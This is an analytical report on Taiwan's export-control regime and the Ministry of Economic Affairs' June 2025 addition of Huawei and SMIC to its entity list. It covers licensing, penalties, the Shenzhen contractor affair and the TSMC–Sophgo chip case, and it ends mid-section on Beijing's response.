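# Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs and its 2025 export controls on Huawei and SMIC

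## How Taiwan controls high-tech exports, and who decides

In June 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign parties that Taiwanese firms need a government licence to export to. The ministry confirmed the decision on 15 June, five days after the updated list came out (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list*, 2025).

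Huawei, a Shenzhen company best known for phones and network equipment, also designs the Ascend line of AI processors. In May 2025, the US warned that using these chips without a licence breaks its export rules, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest chipmaker, manufactures chips that other companies design, including Huawei.

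Huawei and SMIC both have reason to buy from Taiwan, which is home to TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and to many smaller firms that serve the chip industry. Some sell materials and process equipment. Others build clean rooms or install the systems that feed chemicals to the machines, and several of these have worked on plants in China. Bloomberg expected the June 2025 listing to cut off the two companies' access to Taiwan's plant construction technologies, materials and equipment, according to *Taiwan places export controls on Huawei and SMIC*, a summary of its report. How much access they actually lose depends on what Taiwanese law covers.

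### The duty to get a licence

Exports from Taiwan are allowed unless a rule restricts them. The main restriction on technology is in Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, last amended in 2019. It covers strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), the legal category for goods and related technology that the government controls for security reasons. Exporters of SHTC need authorisation and must truthfully declare what the goods are for and who the end user is, who may not be the buyer.

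Under Article 13, the MOEA announces which goods count as SHTC and which destinations are "restricted regions". The ministry can therefore widen or narrow the controls by publishing a new announcement, without a vote in the legislature.

The MOEA's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) put the International Trade Administration (ITA), the ministry's trade agency, in charge of licensing. Exporters must check their products against several control lists. The two oldest cover military goods and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Others apply to particular destinations, such as Iran and Russia. The ministry keeps adding to the lists. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 it proposed 18 more items, including advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, and opened a 60-day preview of the changes.

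The exporter also has to check the customer against the ITA's list of foreign companies, organizations and people. This report calls it Taiwan's entity list to distinguish it from the American one. The list had 10,844 names after the June 2025 update, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

### Every product, or only some?

Press reports differed on which exports to Huawei and SMIC require a Taiwanese firm to get approval. The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) said firms need approval before exporting "any products" to the two companies, while MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) mentioned a permit only for "controlled items". A firm selling SMIC office furniture or ordinary cleaning fluid would need a licence only if The Star's description is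 correct.

The ministry's announcement *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022) defines which goods count as strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). Goods on the control lists count, as do unlisted goods whose end use or end user might serve the production of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. The announcement sets out a series of circumstances, any one of which is enough to meet the weapons criterion, so officials do not have to show a weapons link case by case. The first circumstance listed is that the foreign trading partner is on Taiwan's entity list.

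So "any products" is the correct reading. Solvent that any other factory in Shanghai could order freely becomes an SHTC when SMIC orders it, and Article 13 then applies. MLex's wording is technically accurate, since everything sold to a listed company is a controlled item, but a reader would naturally take it to mean the goods on the control lists.

The announcement dates from 2022, three years before the listing, but the structure hasn't changed. The accounting firm EY, in its January 2026 newsletter *安永稅務焦點*, describes separate controls by goods, by customer and by use. An export that meets any one of the three tests may need a licence. Specialists call this sort of provision a "catch-all", and Taiwan has had one since January 2004, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS.

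Most of the other circumstances in the announcement are warning signs about buyers who are not on any list. For example, the customer won't explain what the product is for, the price makes no commercial sense, or the final consignee is a freight forwarder. EY gives the example of a small bakery that orders a precision computer. These signs are the law's main safeguard against diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden end user through a false declaration, a front company or a third country. A front company will usually not be on the list, so stopping the sale depends largely on the exporter noticing something odd and acting on it.

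The word "product" also limits the controls. The Foreign Trade Act regulates trade in goods and the patents, copyrights and other intellectual property attached to them. An expert consulted by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, for its March 2025 investigation report (Control Yuan's *調查報告*) pointed out that the controls cover only technology connected with goods, not pure technology or important data. An engineer supervising pipework in Shenzhen may not be exporting any goods. Bloomberg's expectation therefore looks sounder for materials and equipment than for construction know-how, and even for those exports the law requires a licence rather than imposing a ban.

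### From the application to the port

To get a licence, the exporter sends the ITA an application, the transaction documents and a written assurance of end use, which can come from the foreign importer, the end user or the importing country's government. If the goods came to Taiwan from a country that requires its own approval for re-export, the exporter must attach that approval. An ordinary licence lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Firms with an internal compliance programme that the ITA has recognised can get three-year licences covering many buyers. The regulations also relax the licence requirement for some shipments to the United States and Japan, but only after the exporter has checked that the buyer is not on the entity list.

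An official flow chart of the review, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), makes it fairly clear what a place on the list does to an application. A routine case takes three working days. If the buyer is on the entity list or on a separate watch list, or if officials have doubts about a buyer on neither, the case goes to a much slower track:

- The authorities responsible for that type of product have ten working days to judge whether the declared use fits the goods.
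- Taiwan's offices abroad, or other agencies, have fifteen working days to look into the buyer and the end use.
- The ITA gathers these opinions, along with those of cooperating investigators on the American side.
- An interagency meeting, with ten working days, can take up disputed cases, and a strategy group has fifteen more for cases that raise policy questions.

These steps would take 50 working days if done one after another, and they end in either a licence or a refusal. The test on the chart is whether the sale carries a risk of weapons proliferation, with no separate box for whether it would help a Chinese company make better AI chips. To refuse a sale to Huawei on that ground, an official would presumably have to connect it to weapons or rely on the wider purpose of national security in Article 13.

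At the border, the Customs Administration, part of the Ministry of Finance, tries to intercept controlled goods that leave without a licence, which its officers must first recognise. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state-backed laboratory that has identified controlled goods for the MOEA for about 20 years, built a database of its past findings that went into use in February 2024, according to a follow-up table from the watchdog, the Control Yuan (*監察院財政及經濟委員會調查報告結案情形一覽表*, 2026). The database should help officers identify unfamiliar machines, but it is less obviously useful when ordinary goods are shipped with papers that name a false end user.

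The regulations allow checks after the goods have been exported. Exporters must keep their documents for five years, and officials can demand information about where the goods ended up.

### Penalties

The consequences of exporting without a licence depend mostly on the destination. The restricted regions are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China, but China is restricted only for twelve types of equipment for making chips on silicon wafers, including lithography machines, etchers, ion implanters and deposition equipment. Under the ministry's 2022 announcement, China is an unrestricted destination for every other kind of SHTC, and EY described the same arrangement in January 2026.

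| Export without a licence | Penalty under the Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|
| Any SHTC to Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both; the firm also loses its trading rights for one month to one year, or its registration |
| One of the twelve types of chipmaking equipment to China | The same |
| Any other SHTC to China | No prison; an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or suspension of trading rights for one month to one year, or loss of registration |
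| SHTC to any other destination | The same administrative penalties |

An employee who ships an etching machine to SMIC without a licence could go to prison, and the employer faces a criminal fine. Shipping AI servers to Huawei without a licence is an administrative offence, with a maximum fine of NT$3 million (roughly US$100,000), less than the price of a single top-end AI server. Suspension or loss of registration would hurt an established exporter far more than the fine, but probably not a shell company set up for one deal. The authorities can be stricter about particular destinations within the administrative range. Global Sanctions gives NT$1 million as the set fine for a first offence against the controls on Russia and Belarus.

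China's odd position dates from 2012. Until then, an employee who exported any listed item to China without a permit risked up to five years in prison. That May, Shih reported in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) that the government was about to remove criminal liability for everything except the twelve types of chipmaking equipment. The Foreign Trade Act's record of amendments has no entry for 2012, so the change evidently came through the ministry's power to define restricted regions. On the face of the Act, a minister could use the same power to make more exports to China criminal again.

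Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan in June 2026, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026), although officials were considering stricter rules.

### Lists borrowed from abroad

Taiwan has copied much of its export control list from abroad. The main international body for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries agree on a common list of weapons and sensitive technology. Three similar groups cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods. Taiwan belongs to none of the four but bases its control list on their guidelines, and in January 2009 it adopted the European Union's dual-use and military lists, according to BIS.

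Foreign companies and governments easily recognise the list Taiwan borrows, but Taiwan also inherits its delays. Wassenaar members, including Russia, decide by consensus, and adding an item can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of export control laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures aimed at a particular country. The Netherlands and Japan got around these limits by adding chipmaking equipment under their own laws, and the Control Yuan urged Taiwan to do the same.

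The ITA bases Taiwan's entity list mainly on the sanctions and control lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly countries, WorldECR reported. The list is not based on a Wassenaar model.

### The American rules

The closest counterpart to Taiwan's list is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive items covered by US export rules only under licence. The department added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Taiwan does not adopt US designations automatically, and it listed the two companies about five years later. The gap between the lists extended beyond these two companies. In August 2026 a Taiwan-based researcher was still urging the government to review companies that Washington had listed before 2022, but advised against copying every American decision, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*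 (2026).

At first the US Entity List did not stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, because chips made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company were largely outside US export rules. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) changed that by extending US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a direct product of them. In August 2020 Washington expanded the version of the rule aimed at Huawei, so that a chip made anywhere with American tools could need a US licence if Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC relies on American tools, and its supply to Huawei ended.

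American law had therefore cut off Huawei's most important Taiwanese supplier almost five years before the MOEA acted. The MOEA's decision added a duty under Taiwanese law that covered goods with no American content and that Taiwan's own officials could enforce. It also departed from the practice of US allies. In its survey, written before the listing, CSIS found that no ally had publicly placed controls of this kind on Chinese AI and chip companies.

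CSIS found no real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) among US allies. Taiwan requires a licence when goods leave the island or, in some cases, pass through its ports. This requirement does not extend to goods made in foreign factories from Taiwanese designs, as the FDPR can for American designs. By November 2026, the MOEA was planning to align its regulations with the FDPR under Taiwan's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, as Chuang reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026).

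### The people in charge

J.W. Kuo (Kuo Jyh-huei) was minister at the time of the listing. He took office on 20 May 2024 after chairing Topco Scientific, a chip-industry supplier whose Chinese subsidiary had worked at a plant linked to Huawei. Kuo's ministry defined SHTC and restricted regions, while the ITA beneath it kept the entity list and issued licences. The regulations also require the MOEA to form a task force with other agencies to decide whether a suspected export is an SHTC and to investigate where goods have gone.

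The MOEA needs the approval of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, to prohibit or control trade with a whole country on national security grounds, and must then send the measure to the legislature for ratification. Raising penalties above those in the Foreign Trade Act would require amending the Act.

By 17 June 2026, Kuo was no longer minister. That day, Minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators that the MOEA had begun work on amendments to tighten control of AI chip exports to China. TechNews reported in *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026) that Kung promised to move quickly but said the ministry could not finalise the changes until it had consulted the national security authorities, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance, which runs customs.

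## Two earlier cases: Taiwanese contractors and TSMC-made chips

Taiwanese companies had caused two controversies over Huawei before the June 2025 listing. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that four of them were helping build chip plants in Shenzhen for companies linked to Huawei. A year later, a chip that TSMC had made for a different Chinese customer turned up inside a Huawei AI processor.

### The contractors in Shenzhen

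Bloomberg published its report on 3 October 2023. Its reporters had visited Shenzhen in late August and recognised some of the contractors from the names and logos on workers' safety vests, according to a passage reproduced by OODA Loop. They saw staff from a unit of Topco Scientific and a subsidiary of L&K Engineering at one large, nearly finished site. A subsidiary of United Integrated Services had people at another site across town. The fourth firm, Cica-Huntek Chemical Technology, had announced its contracts on its own website.

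The work was at three plants, run by Pengxinwei (PXW), Pensun and SwaySure. Bloomberg believed that all three belonged to a chip supply network that Huawei was quietly setting up. The United States had put PXW on its Entity List in December 2022. The Control Yuan later collected the details of each firm's work and its reply:

| Firm | Plant | Work | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| L&K Engineering | PXW and Pensun | Building interiors, mechanical and electrical piping | Its Chinese subsidiary did only basic work, with no restricted materials, controlled products or chipmaking equipment |
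| Topco Scientific | PXW | Wastewater treatment | It did only environmental engineering and supplied no chip materials or equipment; its Suzhou subsidiary won the contract in early 2022, before the US listed PXW |
| United Integrated Services | SwaySure | Interior renovation | It never signed an engineering contract with Huawei; a subsidiary did the SwaySure job, and all its business follows Taiwan's policies and laws |
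| Cica-Huntek | PXW and Pensun | Chemical supply systems, from June 2022 | It supplied no chipmaking process equipment to either company |

None of the four firms denied working at the plants. United Integrated Services denied having Huawei as a client, but Bloomberg's claim was about plants with ties to Huawei, such as SwaySure. The other three firms said that what they supplied wasn't sensitive. That may well be true, but a chip plant can't run without chemical supply lines and wastewater treatment, so the firms could have followed the rules and still helped Huawei. Bloomberg also listed the French gas company Air Liquide as a supplier at PXW.

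Topco's point about timing applies to the signing of the contract but not to all the work that followed. Bloomberg saw staff from a Topco unit in Shenzhen about eight months after the US listed PXW. Their presence was not in itself a violation, because a US listing does not forbid all business with a company.

### Kuo's connection to Topco

Kuo was Topco's chairman when Bloomberg's report came out. In April 2024 the premier-designate, Cho Jung-tai, chose Kuo, a Topco cofounder, as the next economics minister, according to Taipei Times' *Cho names new economics minister*.

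Legislators from the opposition Kuomintang objected. One of them, Wang Hung-wei, said the Topco group had branches in 12 Chinese cities and five subsidiaries registered in China, Taipei Times (2024) reported. The group, accused of helping China build a chip plant, said that a subsidiary in Suzhou had agreed to process wastewater for PXW and that the contract did not involve semiconductor materials.

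The company gave both explanations, in 2023 and 2024. Neither Taipei Times nor the Control Yuan quoted Kuo on the PXW contract, before or after he became minister. The Control Yuan's published report mentions him only in a footnote, as Topco's chairman at the time and later minister, and contains no finding about any part he played in the contract.

### What the ministry did

Wang Mei-hua, Kuo's predecessor as minister, said on the day the story broke that the four firms were not supplying Huawei with critical technologies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan firms not supplying key technologies to Huawei* (2023). The next day, she agreed to open an investigation when legislators questioned her, The Jordan Times reported. She told them that Topco, L&K and United Integrated Services had only done construction work, according to Taiwan News, and promised to remind Taiwanese businesses to respect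 national security law and US restrictions.

Wang had therefore described the work in fairly reassuring terms before her officials investigated it. She also called it low-end and gave wastewater as the example. That description fits Topco's contract better than Cica-Huntek's chemical supply systems, which feed the production process itself.

The MOEA summoned the firms for questioning. It planned to check whether they had exported sensitive technology or products with military uses, The Independent reported. But the probe was mainly about investment. Taiwanese companies need the government's permission to invest in China. *Taiwan investigates firms that worked with Chinese companies reportedly supplying Huawei* reports that Emile Chang, the MOEA official in charge of reviewing investments, said the probe would compare the firms' activities there with what the ministry had approved. Wang put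 the maximum fine at NT$25 million (roughly US$780,000), according to TechCentral. That is about eight times the highest administrative fine for exporting without a licence.

Starting with the investment rules made sense. Three of the firms were working through Chinese subsidiaries, which could hire local staff and buy local materials without shipping anything from Taiwan. Export licensing would not have covered that work, but the investment approvals gave the ministry some power over the parent companies. Cica-Huntek may have been different, because Bloomberg named the Taiwanese company itself and a chemical supply system includes a lot of equipment. If some of it came from Taiwan, the export rules could have applied.

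It is unclear what the ministry concluded. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had been asked for a preliminary report within a month. But the Control Yuan's account, published 17 months later, mentions only Wang's promise to investigate.

### The Control Yuan's report

Lin Wen-cheng, the Control Yuan member who investigated the affair, completed the report on 21 March 2025 after obtaining files from the MOEA and other agencies and consulting outside experts. The report has three findings, but the published version leaves out the second. The instructions at the end show that this finding went to the MOEA, which was to review the matter, make improvements and reply. The omitted finding may also include the result of the 2023 probe, if the Control Yuan learned it.

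The first finding is mostly about Taiwan's position between the United States and China. Lin warned that Washington might retaliate if it believed Taiwan was helping China's technology industry, since much of Taiwan's chip technology came from America. The report also repeats press speculation that American officials were behind the Bloomberg story and meant it as a warning, but offers no evidence.

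The third finding deals with the law. Taiwan protects sensitive technology through many separate laws and regulations, which Lin sorted into six groups:

- trade secrets in technologies that the government considers vital to the nation
- ordinary trade secrets
- state secrets
- exports of goods and related technology
- investment in China and travel between the two sides
- the results of government-funded research

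The contractors' work shows how an activity can fall outside all of these groups. In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to punish economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". The first list of these, published two months after Bloomberg's report, had 22 entries. One was the technology for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. (A smaller number of nanometres generally means a more advanced process.) But the new offences cover the misuse of trade secrets. A contractor that sells its own know-how to a Chinese customer hasn't stolen anything, and if it ships no goods from Taiwan, the export rules do little to stop it either.

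A single law might have closed some of these gaps. One of the experts, identified in the report only as "A", said the government had twice tried to pass a sensitive-technology protection law. Both attempts failed because the bills were too broad and industry objected, though companies were divided. Those that depended on the Chinese market feared losing business, while those that competed with Chinese firms wanted stronger protection against theft. Expert A thought a bill limited to specific core technologies would have a better chance.

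The same expert recommended putting export controls in a separate law and no longer leaving economic questions of national security to the MOEA. The summary of this advice doesn't give a reason, but presumably it is that the ministry also promotes the industries it would have to restrain. The Control Yuan did not adopt the proposal and asked for milder measures: regular reviews of the existing laws, better coordination between ministries, and stronger investigation and enforcement.

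Lin was more forceful about China, arguing that Taiwan should control technology exports there more strictly than exports to other countries because Beijing threatens to attack Taiwan. Apart from the twelve types of chipmaking equipment, the MOEA's rules did nearly the opposite. Lin pointed out that American warnings on the subject went back to 2003, when the US defence official Richard Lawless raised it with TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and other Taiwanese executives. Lin also claimed that Taiwanese technology companies had since helped China improve its weapons. The published text does not name the companies or weapons, so it's hard to judge how much help Lin had in mind.

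### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

The FDPR stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, but TSMC could still make chips for many other Chinese companies. One was Sophgo, a chip designer allied with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining hardware. As with TSMC's other customers, Sophgo supplied a design and TSMC made the chips.

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside. It matched the one that Sophgo had ordered, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a report carried in South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department that October and suspended shipments to Sophgo. (Taipei Times (2025) dated the notice to October 2023, but Taiwan News placed the discovery in autumn 2024, so the earlier year is probably a slip.)

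Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it had "nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market. The matching design is good evidence that the chip came from Sophgo's order, but it does not show how the chip got to Huawei or what anyone at Sophgo knew about it.

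Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips with this design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. He also argued that TSMC should have turned down the order because the design was for AI and the customer was headquartered in China, where the chips might easily be passed on to a restricted company.

This argument matters because TSMC could have broken US rules in two ways. US export controls barred it from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a US licence. Only the first violation depends on proving that the chips were for Huawei. If the chip was powerful enough to need a licence, TSMC needed one even if everything Sophgo said was true. TSMC also had the chip's design, whereas it had to rely at least partly on Sophgo to learn who would use the finished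 product.

### The American response

In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, Taiwan News reported, citing Reuters. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced two broader measures on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). The department put Sophgo and 15 other Chinese and Singaporean parties on the US Entity List, saying they were helping Beijing develop its own advanced chip production. In the announcement, it did not accuse Sophgo of passing chips to Huawei.

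The other measure was the foundry due diligence rule. (A foundry is a contract chipmaker.) Under this rule, foundries and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted chips for data centres, which need an export licence. Packaging is the step in which a bare chip gets its casing and connections. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that the US government had approved or authorised could attest that the chip was below the performance threshold.
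- The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo such as China, and verify the number of transistors.
- A packaging company approved by the US government could verify the number.

A manufacturer can check how many transistors a chip has, even if the customer lies about what it is for. An order like Sophgo's would need a licence if the chip had too many transistors and Sophgo had no approval, whether or not TSMC discovered that Huawei was behind it. The rule also required more reporting on newer customers who might pose a higher risk of diversion.

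Washington tightened this system again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule mostly concerns remote access to AI chips in data centres, but it also leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC decided to halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, according to sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would mostly be limited to TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

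### The possible fine

TSMC may still have to pay a penalty over the Sophgo order. In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that a settlement could cost the company $1 billion or more. They based the figure on a rule that allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine would therefore require at least $500 million in illegal sales, or about $170 for each of Heim's three million chips.

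The actual penalty could be much smaller than the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid a penalty equal to 27% of its sales to Huawei, $300 million on $1.1 billion of drives, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

The Commerce Department usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and the penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. The department had taken no formal action against TSMC by the time of the Reuters report, and no public charge or settlement appears to have followed. TSMC said it was cooperating with the investigation and had always complied with the rules.

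Kuo, who had been minister for almost a year, defended TSMC on 9 April 2025. He told reporters at the legislature that the company obeyed the law in every country where it operated, and that the ministry had received no information about a possible fine. He also expected TSMC to keep its promise to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. His remarks, as the Taipei Times reported them, did not mention any Taiwanese investigation into how the chips had reached Huawei.

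## The June 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

Two months after Kuo defended TSMC at the legislature, his ministry restricted Taiwanese exports to Huawei without a public announcement. The ITA updated Taiwan's entity list on 10 June 2025, and by Saturday 14 June the new version, which included Huawei and SMIC, was visible on the agency's website, according to Taipei Times. Bloomberg reported the change on Sunday. The ITA confirmed it in a statement later that day, Focus Taiwan reported.

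Press accounts disagree about the date of the listing. TrendForce gives 15 June and The Diplomat's *Taiwan Adds New Export Controls on China’s Chip Industry* gives 14 June, but the ITA itself gives 10 June. TVBS News' *Chinese tech giants face Taiwan export restrictions* (2025) also dates the ITA's statement to 10 June, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The reporter probably confused the statement with the list.

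### The new names

The ITA added 601 entities from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, about one in eighteen of the 10,844 names on the updated list. News reports pointed out that Huawei and SMIC now shared a list with the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The ITA also draws on UN sanctions lists, so the shared listing is little evidence of how Taiwan sees Huawei.

The MOEA listed several of the two companies' subsidiaries at the same time. Taipei Times reported that Huawei's included units in Japan, Russia and Germany, but did not name any of SMIC's. Exporters check the name of the customer that places the order, so a Taiwanese firm selling to Huawei's German office might have found no match if only the parent company were listed. The Japanese unit also loses Taiwan's licence exemption for small shipments to Japan, which the MOEA's regulations limit to goods worth less than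 NT$300,000 (roughly US$10,000).

Taiwan already restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never put the country's leading technology companies or chipmakers on its entity list, according to the Taipei Times.

In The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment*, the legal scholars Ching-Fu Lin and Han-Wei Liu noted that even a USB drive for Huawei might now need a licence. They thought the entity list had caused few difficulties before because it was narrow and fairly straightforward, but they wondered how the government would now enforce such a broad rule across thousands of firms and handle exemptions.

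The ITA reminded manufacturers to check their customers and promised more briefings on the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*. The ITA also warned that customs would not release goods bound for a listed company without a licence.

### The official reason

The ITA said in its statement that it had recently met to review the list. It then updated the list "based on the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations", according to *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list*, a Reuters story in Business Recorder. In an unofficial translation in Export Compliance Daily, the ITA describes the new entities as "involved in arms proliferation activities".

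The ITA presented the review as routine. It said it holds interagency meetings to update the list under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, and that it consults lists from the UN Security Council and allied countries for these updates.

According to press reports, the ITA's statement gave one reason for all 601 additions and none specific to Huawei or SMIC. The ITA did not say that Taiwan was acting against the two companies' work on advanced AI chips. That explanation, which may well be right, came from Bloomberg, as TVBS News noted.

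The legal test for the entity list concerns weapons, so the ITA would probably have cited "arms proliferation" whatever its reasons for listing Huawei, a company known for its phones. The wording doesn't show that officials had evidence of a particular Huawei product in a particular weapon.

The ITA spoke for the ministry throughout, and none of these reports quoted Kuo. On 25 June, ten days after the confirmation, he reported to the legislature on the economy. He discussed the US tariff negotiations, the strength of the New Taiwan dollar and the orders that Taiwanese firms might win as Washington penalised the "red supply chain", meaning Chinese suppliers. TVBS News' *Economic minister sees growth in semiconductors, AI sectors* (2025), an account of the session, reports no comment from him on the listing, so it is unclear what he thought of the decision or how far he was involved in it.

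### Was it about Washington?

Lin and Liu did not accept that the update was routine. They noted that the MOEA had not mentioned the United States, although both companies had been under American export controls for years. In their view, Taiwan was signalling a stronger commitment to the US-led effort to keep critical technologies from China.

Lin and Liu pointed to two pressures on Taiwan. President Trump had announced "reciprocal" tariffs on countries that sold more to the United States than they bought from it, then suspended them for 90 days while governments negotiated. The suspension was days from ending when Lin and Liu wrote. TSMC also faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion or more over the Sophgo chips. Washington needed help because the Sophgo affair had shown how hard it was to police foreign supply chains from the United States. Lin and Liu expected budget cuts at BIS, the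 US export control bureau, to make this even harder.

Taiwan's statements are better evidence than the timing. About a month before the ITA's statement, Taiwan told BIS in public comments that it planned to strengthen its controls on sensitive semiconductors and related technology. Export Compliance Daily reported that Taiwan offered to work more closely with the United States on securing chip supply chains and said it would "extend" its export controls. The quoted passages don't mention Huawei or SMIC, but adding the two companies is an obvious way to extend those controls.

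The ITA's account has some support too. Most of the countries it named have nothing to do with the contest over AI chips, and an update meant only to please Washington wouldn't need to include entities from Myanmar. The ITA added another 145 names on 9 June 2026, almost exactly a year later, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026). That fits a regular cycle of reviews. It is also a little strange for a political signal to go unannounced, though Taiwan could have told American officials privately.

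But regular reviews make the delay harder to explain. If the ITA routinely consults allied lists, it had about five years to copy the American listings of Huawei and SMIC. Taiwan evidently changed how it treated those American decisions.

That change may not have come from Washington. Earlier in 2025, President Lai Ching-te had called China a "foreign hostile force" for the first time and announced measures against infiltration. In March, the Control Yuan had urged the government to apply stricter technology controls to China than to other countries. The Diplomat's article on the new controls cites both American pressure and Lai's willingness to side openly with US technology policy, whereas earlier governments had stayed ambiguous to protect trade with China.

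Alignment with the United States is therefore the more convincing explanation for the choice of Huawei and SMIC, and the ITA came close to admitting it by referring to allied lists. The evidence for a link to the tariff talks is weaker, because Lin and Liu inferred it from the timing and cited no American request for the listing.

### A chemical, a clean room and a chip order

How much trade the listing can block depends on where the goods are shipped from and whether the exporter knows who will use them. Three hypothetical sales illustrate this.

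Suppose a Taiwanese company sells SMIC an acid for cleaning wafers. The acid isn't on any of the control lists, but the company needs a licence under the ministry's 2022 announcement because SMIC is on the entity list. SMIC can write the end-use assurance itself, and the application then goes through the slower review for listed buyers.

The company would not have to repeat this for every drum, because one licence can cover several shipments. Under the MOEA's regulations, an exporter that has sent controlled goods to the same importer at least five times in the past six months may get a two-year licence if the destination is unrestricted, as China is for most products. Orders worth less than NT$150,000 (about US$5,000) still need a licence, but the exporter can submit other supporting documents instead of the end-use assurance. The regulations do not expressly exclude listed buyers from either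 arrangement, though officials could presumably be less willing to grant them to SMIC.

If a distributor in Shanghai places the order on SMIC's behalf, the legal position is less clear. The 2022 announcement refers to a "foreign trading partner" on the list, a phrase that could mean only the distributor. Lin and Liu read the rule more broadly and say exporters need approval if the ultimate user is on the list. Under that reading, the acid needs a licence whichever company signs the order. It needs no licence if the Taiwanese supplier makes it at a factory in China and delivers it from there, because nothing leaves Taiwan.

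Construction work can fall outside the listing for a similar reason. If SMIC hires the Suzhou subsidiary of a Taiwanese engineering firm to build a clean room, and the subsidiary uses Chinese workers and buys its materials locally, the ITA has no export from Taiwan to license. Most of the Shenzhen contractors used this arrangement.

The same project could still require a licence for some of its parts. If the parent company ships air filters from Taiwan, the paperwork may show a sale to its subsidiary, but SMIC will use them. Under Lin and Liu's reading, the rule would cover the filters.

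The chip order is the most troublesome of the three sales. Suppose an obscure Chinese design company orders AI processors from a Taiwanese chipmaker and secretly plans to pass them to Huawei. The design company is not on the entity list. If the processors are powerful enough to be on a control list, they need a licence whoever the buyer is, but the application will name a false end user. If they are not on a control list, the chipmaker may see no reason to apply. On Lin and Liu's reading, the sale legally requires a licence because Huawei is the real user, but in practice the chips will leave Taiwan unless somebody discovers the plan.

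An exporter might detect the plan from the warning signs in the 2022 announcement, such as a customer with almost no business history or a last-minute change of delivery address. The ITA can also warn an exporter about a party that is not on the public list, and a sale to that party then counts as a sale to a listed one. This would help if Taiwanese or American investigators already suspected the front company.

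These safeguards would have been less useful against an order like Sophgo's, because Sophgo was a chip designer and the chips it ordered matched its business. Adding Huawei to the list does not make such a customer look more suspicious. The Diplomat's article on the new controls says the listing closes a key gap that let Chinese companies obtain parts indirectly. That seems too optimistic, and the same article later says that China can reroute imports through intermediaries and shell companies.

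Now that Huawei is on Taiwan's own list, Lin and Liu expected the Taiwanese government to take some of the blame if advanced chips kept reaching it. They pointed out that when TSMC was mainly subject to American rules, a diverted chip was a matter between the company and US regulators.

### Beijing's response

China first denied that the listing was a diplomatic issue. Its embassy in Washington told Export Compliance Daily that relations between Taiwan and Chinese companies were China's internal affairs, and referred questions to the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body for Taiwan policy.

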